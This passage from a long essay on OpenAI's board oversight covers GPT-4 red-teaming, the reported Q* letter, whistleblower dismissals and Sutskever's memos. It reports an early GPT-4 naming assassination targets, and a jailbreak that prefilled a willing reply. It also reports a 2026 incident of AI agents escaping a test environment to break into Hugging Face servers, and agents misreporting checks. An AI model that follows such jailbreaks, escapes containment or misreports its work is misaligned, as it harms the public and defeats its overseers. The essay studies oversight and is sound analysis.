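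If staff prepared detailed files for the DSB, as Microsoft wrote, somebody could have sent copies to the directors. The outside directors each spent about three hours a week on board work and could hardly have studied every file, but they would have needed only a dated list of decisions to find the error about the three enhancements.

Even a complete set of files would not have shown directors that the test in India had skipped its safety review, because a review that never takes place produces no file. To notice the gap, they would have needed a list of every deployment of an OpenAI model above the threshold, including Microsoft's deployments, to compare with the approvals. The same would have been true of GPT-4 Turbo if Murati had let it skip the review. Sending safety reports straight to directors, as OpenAI promised in December 2023, gives them the reports that exist but does not reveal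 a missing review.

The known errors are also weak evidence of how often Altman was wrong, because they came to light only when somebody checked or spoke up, and nobody has published a count of his accurate statements about safety reviews. He may have given the directors dozens of correct reports, or there may be other errors that nobody has found. The outside directors were in much the same position at the time. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Once they had those doubts, even accurate reports were of little use to them, because they could not tell which ones were accurate without checking them all.

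## Whether directors could try the model themselves

A director who can try an unreleased model can check some of what executives say about it. At least one of OpenAI's outside directors, Reid Hoffman, had access to GPT-4 long before the public did. He said in Fortune's *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (2023) that he got access in July or August 2022, realised that this was the turning point he had been predicting, and decided to write a book about AI with GPT-4 as his co-author.

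Will Hurd learned about the model from a briefing. According to The Hill, he later wrote that the briefing "freaked out" him, as only one other had in more than two decades of national security work. The Hill describes the model as the system "now known as GPT4", which suggests that the briefing came before the release.

A third director had seen only a demonstration, according to Nathan Labenz, one of the outsiders who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. His story is the most detailed public account of what a director knew about an unreleased model.

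### Labenz's account

Labenz co-founded Waymark, a company that uses AI to make video adverts and was an OpenAI customer. In late August 2022, OpenAI emailed Waymark access to a new model, which did not yet have a public name, as part of a preview for selected customers. Labenz stayed up testing it, and within two days he told OpenAI that its importance could not be overstated.

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Labenz (2023) recalls an interview in which OpenAI's staff asked him whether the model might be useful for knowledge work. He replied that he already preferred it to going to a doctor, but they told him that earlier models had not broken through and that they weren't certain about this one.

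He asked to help with safety, and OpenAI let him join its red team, which looks for dangerous or faulty behaviour in a model before release. He counted about 30 members, perhaps half of them active. He worked on it unpaid for the next two months, 80 hours a week.

The first version Labenz tested would do whatever the user asked. In one session he played a radical who wanted to slow down AI. After a few rounds the model recommended assassinating people in the field, and when he asked for names it gave them, with reasons for each. He believes that OpenAI had trained this version only to earn high ratings from users, so nothing in the training distinguished good requests from bad ones.

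OpenAI later gave the testers a "safety" version and told them to expect it to refuse all unsafe requests. When Labenz asked it how to kill as many people as possible, it refused. He then wrote the first few words of a willing reply and let the model continue, and it answered the question. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that finding such workarounds took minutes. OpenAI's staff said they could not reproduce the result and asked whether he was really using the new model.

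Labenz asked OpenAI's staff whether the company had set conditions that the model must meet before release, and what it would do if it could not control a more powerful model. They would not tell him. He consulted a few friends in AI safety, who advised him to talk to a board member.

Labenz did so at the end of his two months, some weeks before ChatGPT came out. The director said she had seen a demonstration and heard that the model was quite good. She had not used it but was confident she could get access if she wanted. Labenz urged her to try it and to find out whether OpenAI's control of its models was keeping up with their abilities. She thanked him and said she would look into it.

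Soon afterwards, the staff running the red team called him to a video meeting and removed him from the team for talking to people outside OpenAI. He later worked out that another red teamer had reported him. The director then wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would pursue the matter inside the company. By his account, OpenAI's staff had told her not to trust him. What she did next is not publicly known.

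### How well the account holds up

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks Labenz among its outside testers and confirms much of the background. OpenAI began recruiting the testers in August 2022 and gave them early versions of the model as well as versions with unfinished safety measures. The report also prints the early model's answers beside those of the launch version. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early model offered ideas and the launch version refused.

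This supports what Labenz says about the model, but not what he says about the director. Neither OpenAI nor any director appears to have publicly confirmed or denied the conversation. Labenz has not named the director, but he uses the pronoun "her" once in his essay. All three inside directors were men, so she must have been an outside director.

Labenz first described the testing two weeks after GPT-4's release, in *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution. That account largely matched his later one, but he said only that the programme eventually "wound down", without mentioning the director or his own removal. He has since explained that he was worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website.

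That is a believable reason, and it means the later version went against his business interests. It also shows he had been willing to leave out the most important part. He published the fuller version during the crisis over Altman's dismissal, when many listeners wanted an explanation. He has acknowledged that his memory of the conversation may have changed because he has gone over it so often.

Labenz's opinion of the red team is more open to dispute than his story about the director. For *OpenAI's red team* in the *Financial Times*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen members, many of whom said OpenAI had assessed the model rigorously. Security testers found that the model's answers became considerably safer over time. Labenz left after two months of a roughly six-month process, so he and these testers may all be right about what they saw. Another tester, Aviv Ovadya, was also critical,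 saying in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* that such testing needed to go further.

Labenz told OpenAI that he supported releasing GPT-4 because the good would far outweigh the harm, but he worried about the model after it. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, he saw this as a sensible trial of its safety measures, which he found far better than those he had tested. By November 2023 he thought that things had always been "better than it appeared" to him on the red team.

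Labenz blames the director as well as the company. If someone on OpenAI's board didn't bother to try GPT-4, he wrote, "that's on you". But he also thinks Altman must have failed to tell her how important the model was, because she would otherwise have tried it. He is guessing, since he did not hear what Altman told her. Hoffman, another director, already had the model and thought it was a turning point, and Hurd found a briefing on it alarming, so if Altman was playing GPT-4 down, he was not doing it consistently. Labenz's account also suggests that OpenAI's staff did not yet realize how important the model was, in which case Altman may not have either.

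The company's complaint about him also had some basis, since he had described a secret model to several people outside OpenAI, and a director could reasonably have thought this indiscreet. But his indiscretion did not affect whether the "safety" version worked. The director checked his warning with the staff whose work he was criticising, who had already told him they could not reproduce his results. With access to the model, she could have repeated his test herself in a few minutes, whatever she thought of him.

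### What a director learns from each kind of contact

Staff usually choose the tasks for a demonstration. A director who watches one may learn that the model can do those tasks, but not how often it fails at them. An ordinary demonstration also would not have distinguished the early GPT-4 from a well-controlled model, because both would have drafted a letter or explained a contract competently. The difference appeared only when somebody asked for something terrible. A demonstration of the "safety" version could have been even more misleading. A presenter acting in good faith could have typed in the question about killing people, shown the refusal and moved on.

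A few hours of use would have corrected this, because the director chooses the questions and can rephrase them after a refusal. Labenz spent two months on testing, but he saw how capable the model was on the first night and found the failure of the "safety" version almost as quickly. According to Murgia, the red teamers each spent 10 to 40 hours on testing. OpenAI reported that its outside directors worked three hours a week, so ten hours is less than a month of their board time.

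However, what people learn from using a model depends on what they try and how skilled they are. Hoffman asked it for light bulb jokes and wrote a book with it. He was impressed, and in the interview he described its mistakes as solvable problems. Labenz tested what the model would do for somebody with bad intentions, and came away thinking that OpenAI did not have it under control. He recalls another red teamer reporting "no improvement over GPT-3", which Labenz attributed to poor prompts.

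Users also tend to notice mistakes only where they check. Hoffman, by then among the most experienced GPT-4 users outside the company, had the model write personalised passages for people who received his book. In one copy, it recommended three songs that did not exist, and he sent it out because he had not thought it would get a music list wrong.

A written evaluation covers far more than one person can try. OpenAI measured the launch version of GPT-4 as 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, which no director could have worked out from a few evenings of using the model. But a reader can't learn from a percentage which requests still get through. During the red teaming, Labenz submitted a prompt that told the model to act as a criminal and trick somebody into revealing personal information. He says it worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4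 Turbo in November 2023, and that a subtler wording worked even then.

The people who write an evaluation also choose the examples. OpenAI was fairly open about this, stating that it had cherry-picked the examples in its comparison of early and launch answers and that the red teaming was not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks. One of the launch answers it printed still expressed dislike of Jews. A summary for directors might easily leave out both the warnings and that answer.

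The raw test record consists of the testers' prompts, the model's answers and the testers' messages to each other. A director reading it could have found Labenz's successful attempts on the "safety" version and the staff's reply that they could not reproduce them, a disagreement that summaries tend to leave out. But the record is long and uneven. It would also have included the report of no improvement over GPT-3, and a director would have needed some experience with the model to judge which tester to believe. For a while Labenz wrote about half of the posts in the red team's channel, so much of the record reflected his interests. The record also could not cover dangers that no tester had thought to test for.

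Even a few hours of using a model helps a director interpret everything else they read about it. A director who had got round a refusal would see a refusal rate and know to ask how hard the testers had tried to do the same. Directors also need to know which version they are using. Labenz saw three or four versions in two months, and an evaluation of one may not hold for the next.

### Models that work for hours

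Trying GPT-4 in 2022 meant typing a message and reading the answer. The version Labenz had could keep track of about 45 minutes of conversation, so a director could have read every word of a session. Companies now also use AI models as agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, running programs and using other software, sometimes for hours. A director who only chats with such a model will learn how well it writes and reasons, but little about what it does when working alone.

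Some of GPT-4's testers had already found that trying a model on its own can miss what it does in use. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, had GPT-4 suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Murgia reports that after he connected it to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound. Someone using GPT-4 without those additions would not have seen that. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, said that things behave differently once people use them in the real environment.

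Directors can still learn something useful by giving an agent a piece of their own work, because they know what a good result looks like. They can also compare the agent's final report with the log of what it did and see for themselves whether it claimed to have checked something it never opened. They would learn more by going through several randomly chosen logs from the company's internal deployment with an engineer. The engineer could explain which files and systems the agent was able to change, which may matter more than how clever it is.

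Neither exercise is a good way to find rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, a director who watches ten runs has slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and would have to watch about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance. A part-time director could not do that, and would have to ask the company's engineers to search the logs instead.

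## What staff told the board: the reported letter about Q*

OpenAI's researchers usually know about an unreleased model before the outside directors do, and any of them can contact a director unprompted, as one employee did about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. The best-known example is a letter about a secret project called Q*, which staff reportedly wrote to the board shortly before it dismissed Sam Altman. Nobody has published the letter, and people close to the board soon denied that the board had received it.

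### The report of 22 November 2023

The public heard of the letter from Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), published five days after the dismissal. Two unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that several researchers had written to the board, warning of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. One of the two said that some people at OpenAI thought Q* (pronounced "Q-star") could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. With vast computing resources, the new model could solve certain mathematical problems. These were only at grade-school level, but it did well enough on them to make researchers very optimistic about its future.

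Language models write by predicting the next word, so their answers to the same question can vary, but a maths problem has one right answer. Many researchers therefore treat maths as a test of reasoning. They hope a system that does maths reliably could eventually contribute to new science.

Reuters said it had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. Its sources did not specify the safety concerns in the letter, and they described it as one item on a longer list of the board's grievances, which included worries about selling new technology before understanding the consequences. The staff who wrote the letter did not respond to requests for comment, which suggests that the reporters knew, or thought they knew, who wrote it.

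Reuters also softened the story as it updated it. In what looks like the earliest copy, on the Indian news site NDTV, Reuters called the letter and the algorithm "a catalyst" for the dismissal. One source said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had told employees that a letter about Q* had "precipitated the board's actions". In the South China Morning Post's copy, *Before CEO Altman’s firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough*, the letter and the algorithm are "a key development", and Murati told staff only that a letter went to the board before the dismissal. The researchers "sent" the letter in both of these copies but "wrote" it in the longest version.

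Murati's message is the only sign that the company confirmed the letter. The source took it as an acknowledgement of both Q* and the letter. An OpenAI spokesperson said Murati had alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy. If the spokesperson was right, an employee could easily have mistaken a summary of the upcoming story for confirmation of it, and Reuters would have received its own information back as if it were new evidence. But the spokesperson did not deny that the letter existed.

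### Whether Q* existed

Q* almost certainly existed. The Information, a technology news site, reported on the project separately, and two people familiar with it confirmed to *The Atlantic* that OpenAI had been working on the algorithm and had applied it to maths problems. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* at the end of November 2023, he declined to comment on what he called an "unfortunate leak", which suggests the project was real. Several sources also told Reuters about an "AI scientist" team, which OpenAI had formed from two earlier groups to improve the reasoning of its existing models.

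It is much less clear how important Q* was in November 2023. Solving grade-school maths problems was not new, since OpenAI had reported in March that GPT-4 solved 92 per cent of those in a standard test. Anything alarming about Q* must have been in how it reached its answers or how quickly it was improving, and no public account establishes either. *The Atlantic*'s sources doubted that it was enough of a breakthrough to frighten anyone, although they said some of their colleagues were worried.

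The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed back "the veil of ignorance", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, suggested he may have meant Q*. The timing fits, but Altman did not name the project, and chief executives often describe their companies' research this way.

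Later reports connect Q* with OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In July 2024 the same news agency reported that OpenAI was developing reasoning technology under the code name Strawberry, and that the project had previously been called Q*. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the press identified it as Strawberry. The link is technically plausible, because o1 does better at maths with more computing power, much as the source had said of Q*. But the reported link depends on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not mention Q* when it announced o1. Q* was probably an early stage of the research that led to the reasoning models, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the 2023 system they retained.

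If that is right, the researchers who thought Q* was important had a good case, since reasoning models became central to OpenAI's business. That wouldn't show that they were right about a threat to humanity, or that they wrote to the board about it.

### Whether the board got a letter

Three news outlets contradicted the claim that a letter had arrived. An unnamed source told The Verge that no such letter had ever reached the directors, though Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that this was one source against two. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) summarises a report in The Messenger, whose two sources familiar with the board's thinking said that no letter had arrived and that it wasn't clear anyone had written one. In Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*, Casey Newton reported, citing sources close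 to OpenAI and its board, that the directors never received any formal communication about Q*.

Counting sources doesn't settle the matter, partly because the same one or two people may have spoken to all three outlets. People close to the directors were better placed to know what had reached them than people close to the researchers, who might only have known that somebody was writing a letter. The directors' side also had little to gain from a false denial. In late November 2023 the public was criticising the board for dismissing Altman without explaining why, and a letter from its own frightened scientists would have given it a strong explanation. A director might still have denied the letter to protect the people who wrote it.

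Another letter added to the confusion when someone posted it on GitHub, a code-sharing site, shortly after the dismissal. It purported to come from OpenAI staff and accused Altman and Greg Brockman of deceit and manipulation. Elon Musk then linked to it. Platformer reported that the board had never received that letter either.

Several explanations could reconcile the conflicting accounts. Researchers may have drafted a letter and not sent it, or one of them may have raised Q* with a director informally, which would be consistent with Newton's wording about "formal communication". The sources may also have heard a garbled account of the then-secret memo about Altman's conduct that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sent to the outside directors. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations. More likely than not, no letter about Q* reached the outside directors, but the evidence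 is too limited for much confidence.

A letter about Q* could only have been news to the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Of the three inside directors, Sutskever ran research and must have known about Q*, and Altman and Brockman very probably did too.

### Whether Q* led to the dismissal

The evidence on whether Q* led to the dismissal is much better, and nearly all of it suggests that it did not. The source who denied the letter to The Verge also said that OpenAI's research progress had played no part. Hetzner reported that Toner rejected the speculation that a technical advance had frightened the directors, and that she said all four of them had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them. According to OpenAI, the law firm that reviewed the dismissal found that concerns about safety or the pace of development had not caused it. In the published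 excerpts from his deposition, Sutskever does not mention Q* and says he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

The timing is also evidence against it. Toner said the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman when he tried to push her off the board over a paper she had published in October 2023. If Altman's remark at the summit was about Q*, the advance came in the first half of November, so it could have made the directors hurry but could not have started those discussions.

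Neither Toner nor OpenAI is a neutral witness. People had accused the directors of panicking about AI, which gave Toner a reason to deny it, and OpenAI had every reason to prefer a story without a dangerous discovery. But Toner and OpenAI disagree about almost everything else in the affair, so their agreement on this is stronger evidence than either account alone. No director has said that Q* influenced the vote, and even the two original sources called the letter one factor among several. Q* is therefore very unlikely to have been the main cause, although a worried director might have had it in mind.

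### What a director can do with a warning

If the letter did arrive, it would have made the outside directors aware of a project they could not have asked about before. They could then have asked Altman what Q* was, requested a demonstration and put the project on the agenda.

The directors would then have had to find out whether the researchers were right, but the people who understood Q* all worked at OpenAI. Its managers had a stake in the project, and any researchers who were not worried might have been less cautious than those who wrote the letter, or better informed. Sutskever was unusually well placed to help because he was both a director and a leading AI scientist, but he was also responsible for the research. An outside expert would have needed OpenAI's permission to examine the model. The director who heard Nathan Labenz's warning about GPT-4 in 2022 had the same difficulty, and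 went back to the staff whose work Labenz had criticised.

The employee's news about the test in India was easier to act on. A director who knew nothing about language models could use the DSB's decisions to check whether Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without approval. "This discovery could threaten humanity" is a prediction, and a director who cannot judge it must rely on somebody who can. A letter about Q* would have been more useful if it had included facts a director could check, such as dated test results, what the company had agreed to do before continuing, and whether it had done so.

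A director who asks management about a warning reveals that somebody gave one. If only twenty people know about the project, management has few people to suspect. The director can wait, or ask about several projects at once, but either makes it harder to get a clear answer quickly.

Employees also had financial reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024, as Hetzner described, the news site Vox revealed that people leaving OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said he had signed only to keep his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, gave up his equity to avoid signing. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Current employees who expected to leave one day also had to consider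 these agreements.

Staff may have found even the inquiry into Altman's dismissal hard to approach. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. The investigators' more than 30,000 documents could partly make up for this, but not for things people had only said aloud.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

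Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, did send a warning to directors, and later lost his job. His team studied how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models and research secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, and after a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of directors.

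According to Aschenbrenner, the directors then pressed management about security, management was unhappy that he had gone to the board, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning. In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed a report that OpenAI had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but did not make clear what the information was. Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a document about future safety and security measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had told him that it dismissed him instead of warning him again because of the memo.

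OpenAI denied this. It told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they had not led to his departure. It also said it had dealt with the security incident and told the board about it before he joined the company. Aschenbrenner said the incident happened after he wrote his memo, so he and OpenAI may have been describing different incidents.

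The memo reached the directors and, if Aschenbrenner is right, prompted them to ask questions, as a warning from staff should. It also brought him to the attention of the managers he had criticised. His claim about why OpenAI dismissed him is harder to assess because it depends on what somebody told him in a meeting. The company would have been unlikely to give that reason publicly, but Izmailov's dismissal at the same time suggests that OpenAI was also pursuing leaks for their own sake. The memo and the concern about leaks may both have contributed, because a company that already regards an employee as disloyal is likely to be stricter about a shared document.

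Aschenbrenner's subject was also well suited to a board, because directors don't need to understand how a model reasons to ask who can copy it and whether anyone has tried.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. The signatories argued that AI companies know much about the abilities and dangers of their systems that the public does not, and have little obligation to share it. They also noted that ordinary whistleblower protections cover people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

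The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who went public with confidential information after other methods had failed. They also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with a company's directors, regulators and an independent expert organisation.

The word "verifiably" matters because the text Musk linked to was anonymous, and readers could not tell whether any OpenAI employee had written it. If a trusted outside organisation confirmed that a sender worked at the company and passed on only the message, directors could take the warning seriously without learning the sender's name. This would have helped with a letter about Q*, though it would have protected the senders less if only a few people knew the details in it. It would not have shown the directors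 whether the letter's claims were true.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline may be adequate for reporting harassment or fraud, but how useful it is for warning about a model depends on who reads the report first and whether that person works for the executives concerned. The signatories evidently did not think the existing arrangements were enough, and some of them had used OpenAI's internal procedures.

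### The dismissals of October 2026

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which a large group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to investigate.

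Part of their work was on the written reasoning that models produce before answering. Researchers read it to catch models planning something they should not do, and the three worried that newer models' reasoning was becoming less informative. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a paper on the subject by researchers from several companies.

OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In the same article, Wang said the reason was her access to an executive's email. She had needed it for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3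 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said the company had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

All three believe the company was punishing them for their safety work. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying they were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation." In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders replied that the decisions had nothing to do with raising concerns. They said an investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, which Aschenbrenner's account contradicts.

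Three close collaborators lost their jobs at once for different stated reasons, which could well have been a pretext. But an investigation that began with one person's messages could also have led to the others, and OpenAI may have legal reasons for not publishing what it found. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi thinks Aschenbrenner's case may have affected how OpenAI handled this one, because explaining its reasons to him explicitly had made the company look worse.

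It is not clear that Korbak, Wang or Balesni had warned the board before their dismissal. Afterwards they wrote *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they published on 8 October and addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety decisions on models, and to two advisory groups. They asked OpenAI to admit outside auditors as it had promised, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. Korbak said he had been raising concerns about monitoring for months, but he did not say he had raised them with directors.

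Balesni did have contact with directors while working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he did this work "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". This sounds like ordinary work that senior people knew about and supported, rather than a warning that bypassed management. The three also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo". They said that OpenAI had never raised this with them and that they believed it was a mistaken assumption. It is not public what the memo was or who had allegedly shared it with whom.

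The comparison with Aschenbrenner is loose, because he said that OpenAI had punished him for going to directors, whereas the 2026 dispute is mainly about what researchers may tell outsiders. Even so, an employee thinking of writing to a director will have noticed that Balesni lost his job despite his discussions with board members. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. At the end of October, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight.

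## From private memos to dismissal and return

The information that led the outside directors to dismiss Altman came from two of his executives. In the interview that Transformer transcribed, Toner said the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes for some time. Then, mostly in October 2023, two executives told them things about Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. She did not name them, but based on later testimony they were almost certainly Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

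According to Toner, they said that they could not trust Altman, that he was not the right person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence, and that there was no point in giving him feedback. They also used the phrase "psychological abuse". Ortutay and O'Brien reported her testimony that the decision began when Sutskever confided some of his concerns. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

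Murati had complained to Altman himself long before that. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022 that became a trial exhibit. In it, Murati wrote that constant panic was causing chaos, that priorities kept changing and that she did not want to hear of Altman's concerns from other people. She wrote that he often told her an area was failing but also that he did not know what was going on, so she advised him to come to her and ask for reviews until he understood.

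None of these reported complaints is about a dangerous model. Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". That fits OpenAI's position that safety was not the reason for the dismissal, but one of the incidents she passed on involved a safety review.

### Sutskever's memos

In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever described how he wrote his memos. He first talked to the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Toner. Then one of them, most likely D'Angelo, or all three asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims. He wrote on the first page that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

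Sutskever sent the memo only to the outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He did not send it to Altman, who he thought "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". He also sent the board a critical memo about Greg Brockman, the chairman. Sutskever's lawyers have a copy of that memo, but it has not become public.

Reports differ on the length of the material. Sutskever confirmed under oath that the memo about Altman was 52 pages long. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *The New Yorker* that he had compiled about 70 pages. Their figure covers memos about both Altman and Brockman, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. The other 18 or so pages are therefore probably the Brockman memo, though nobody can confirm this without seeing it.

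Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified at trial that he had gathered evidence for the board for about a year. In the deposition he said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and he thought this had happened when other directors left in 2023. Those departures cost the outside directors their majority, but they also made Sutskever willing to give them the vote they needed.

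### What Sutskever knew at first hand

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through parts of the memo with Sutskever and asked how he knew each thing. He said that most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati.

| Subject in the memos | How Sutskever knew | Did he check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflicting statements to him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, about how OpenAI would be run | Altman's dealings with him, at first hand | Not asked in the published excerpts |
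| Altman's claim that lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip its safety review | Screenshots from Murati | Did not speak to Jason Kwon, whose advice was in dispute |
| Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive | Did not speak to Lightcap |
| Brockman's departure from an earlier employer | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
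| Alleged retaliation against Murati for criticising Altman | Screenshots that included Murati's own review of Altman | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who was at their meetings |

Murati's screenshots recorded what Altman wrote, so the evidence was not all hearsay. The directors had also spoken to Murati themselves. But they had fewer independent witnesses than it appeared. If Murati told them something and they then read it in Sutskever's memo, they might have thought two executives had confirmed it. The account of Y Combinator had passed through Lightcap, Murati and Sutskever before it reached a director.

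When asked why he had not checked with the people he named, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He did not know whether the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. In 2023 he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but he later realised he had not known. He told Eddy that second-hand knowledge could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation".

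The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever did not know of any director having done so. They may have done so without his knowledge, and his published testimony doesn't cover everything the three outsiders did. Still, his account fits his view that the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced. Toner, by contrast, recalled several weeks of intensive discussion. Both could be right if the directors spent those weeks discussing the evidence they had rather than looking for more.

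### Why the directors told almost no one

The directors told almost nobody except their lawyers. Toner said that once Altman had any inkling of their plans, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could act. Sutskever had used disappearing email for a similar reason. On 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, and they told him the next day.

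The fear was reasonable. Interviews with Kwon, Lightcap and the others named in the memo would very likely have alerted Altman within days. He could then have stopped the dismissal by winning over any one of the four directors who signed, including Sutskever, who worked for him.

But the secrecy left people whose cooperation the directors needed unprepared. The first was Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and appeared to have been caught off guard, according to Fortune (2023). Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad*, a collection of messages from the trial, includes a text that Murati sent to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, at 11:44 on the morning of the dismissal. She said she had something extremely urgent and asked for five minutes of his time. Other messages in the collection show that the timestamps are in Pacific time, so she sent the text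 about a quarter of an hour before the directors told Altman he was dismissed.

Staff had only the announcement that Altman had not been consistently candid. On Sunday, 19 November, the board issued another statement, which Field quotes, saying that Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The statement was more specific about the harm but still gave no example. Murati texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, "I'm not putting my name on this", apparently about that statement.

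The directors may have withheld the evidence partly to protect their sources. Publishing Murati's screenshots would probably have identified her to Altman while he was negotiating his return. The directors could have said much more if Murati had told staff about her part in the decision, but Toner testified that she seemed "totally uninterested" in doing so.

### The revolt

Murati began trying to bring Altman back almost immediately. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Toner said that Murati did not want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and that she waited to see how things would turn out without realizing she could legitimize it herself.

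On Sunday evening the directors explained their reasons to Murati and told her that they wanted somebody else in charge that night. They chose Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video site Twitch. Murati texted Altman during the meeting that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". Both quotations are her descriptions of their views. Altman asked whether they wanted OpenAI's intellectual property to go to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and added "that's what team thinks".

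The suspicion had some basis. Sutskever testified that during the weekend the remaining directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a proposal to merge the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He opposed it and said the other directors were a lot more supportive. The talks were very brief, and he did not know which side had started them. They took place after the dismissal, so they are weak evidence of a motive for it. But employees who had not seen the screenshots had little reason to prefer the directors' explanation to their own.

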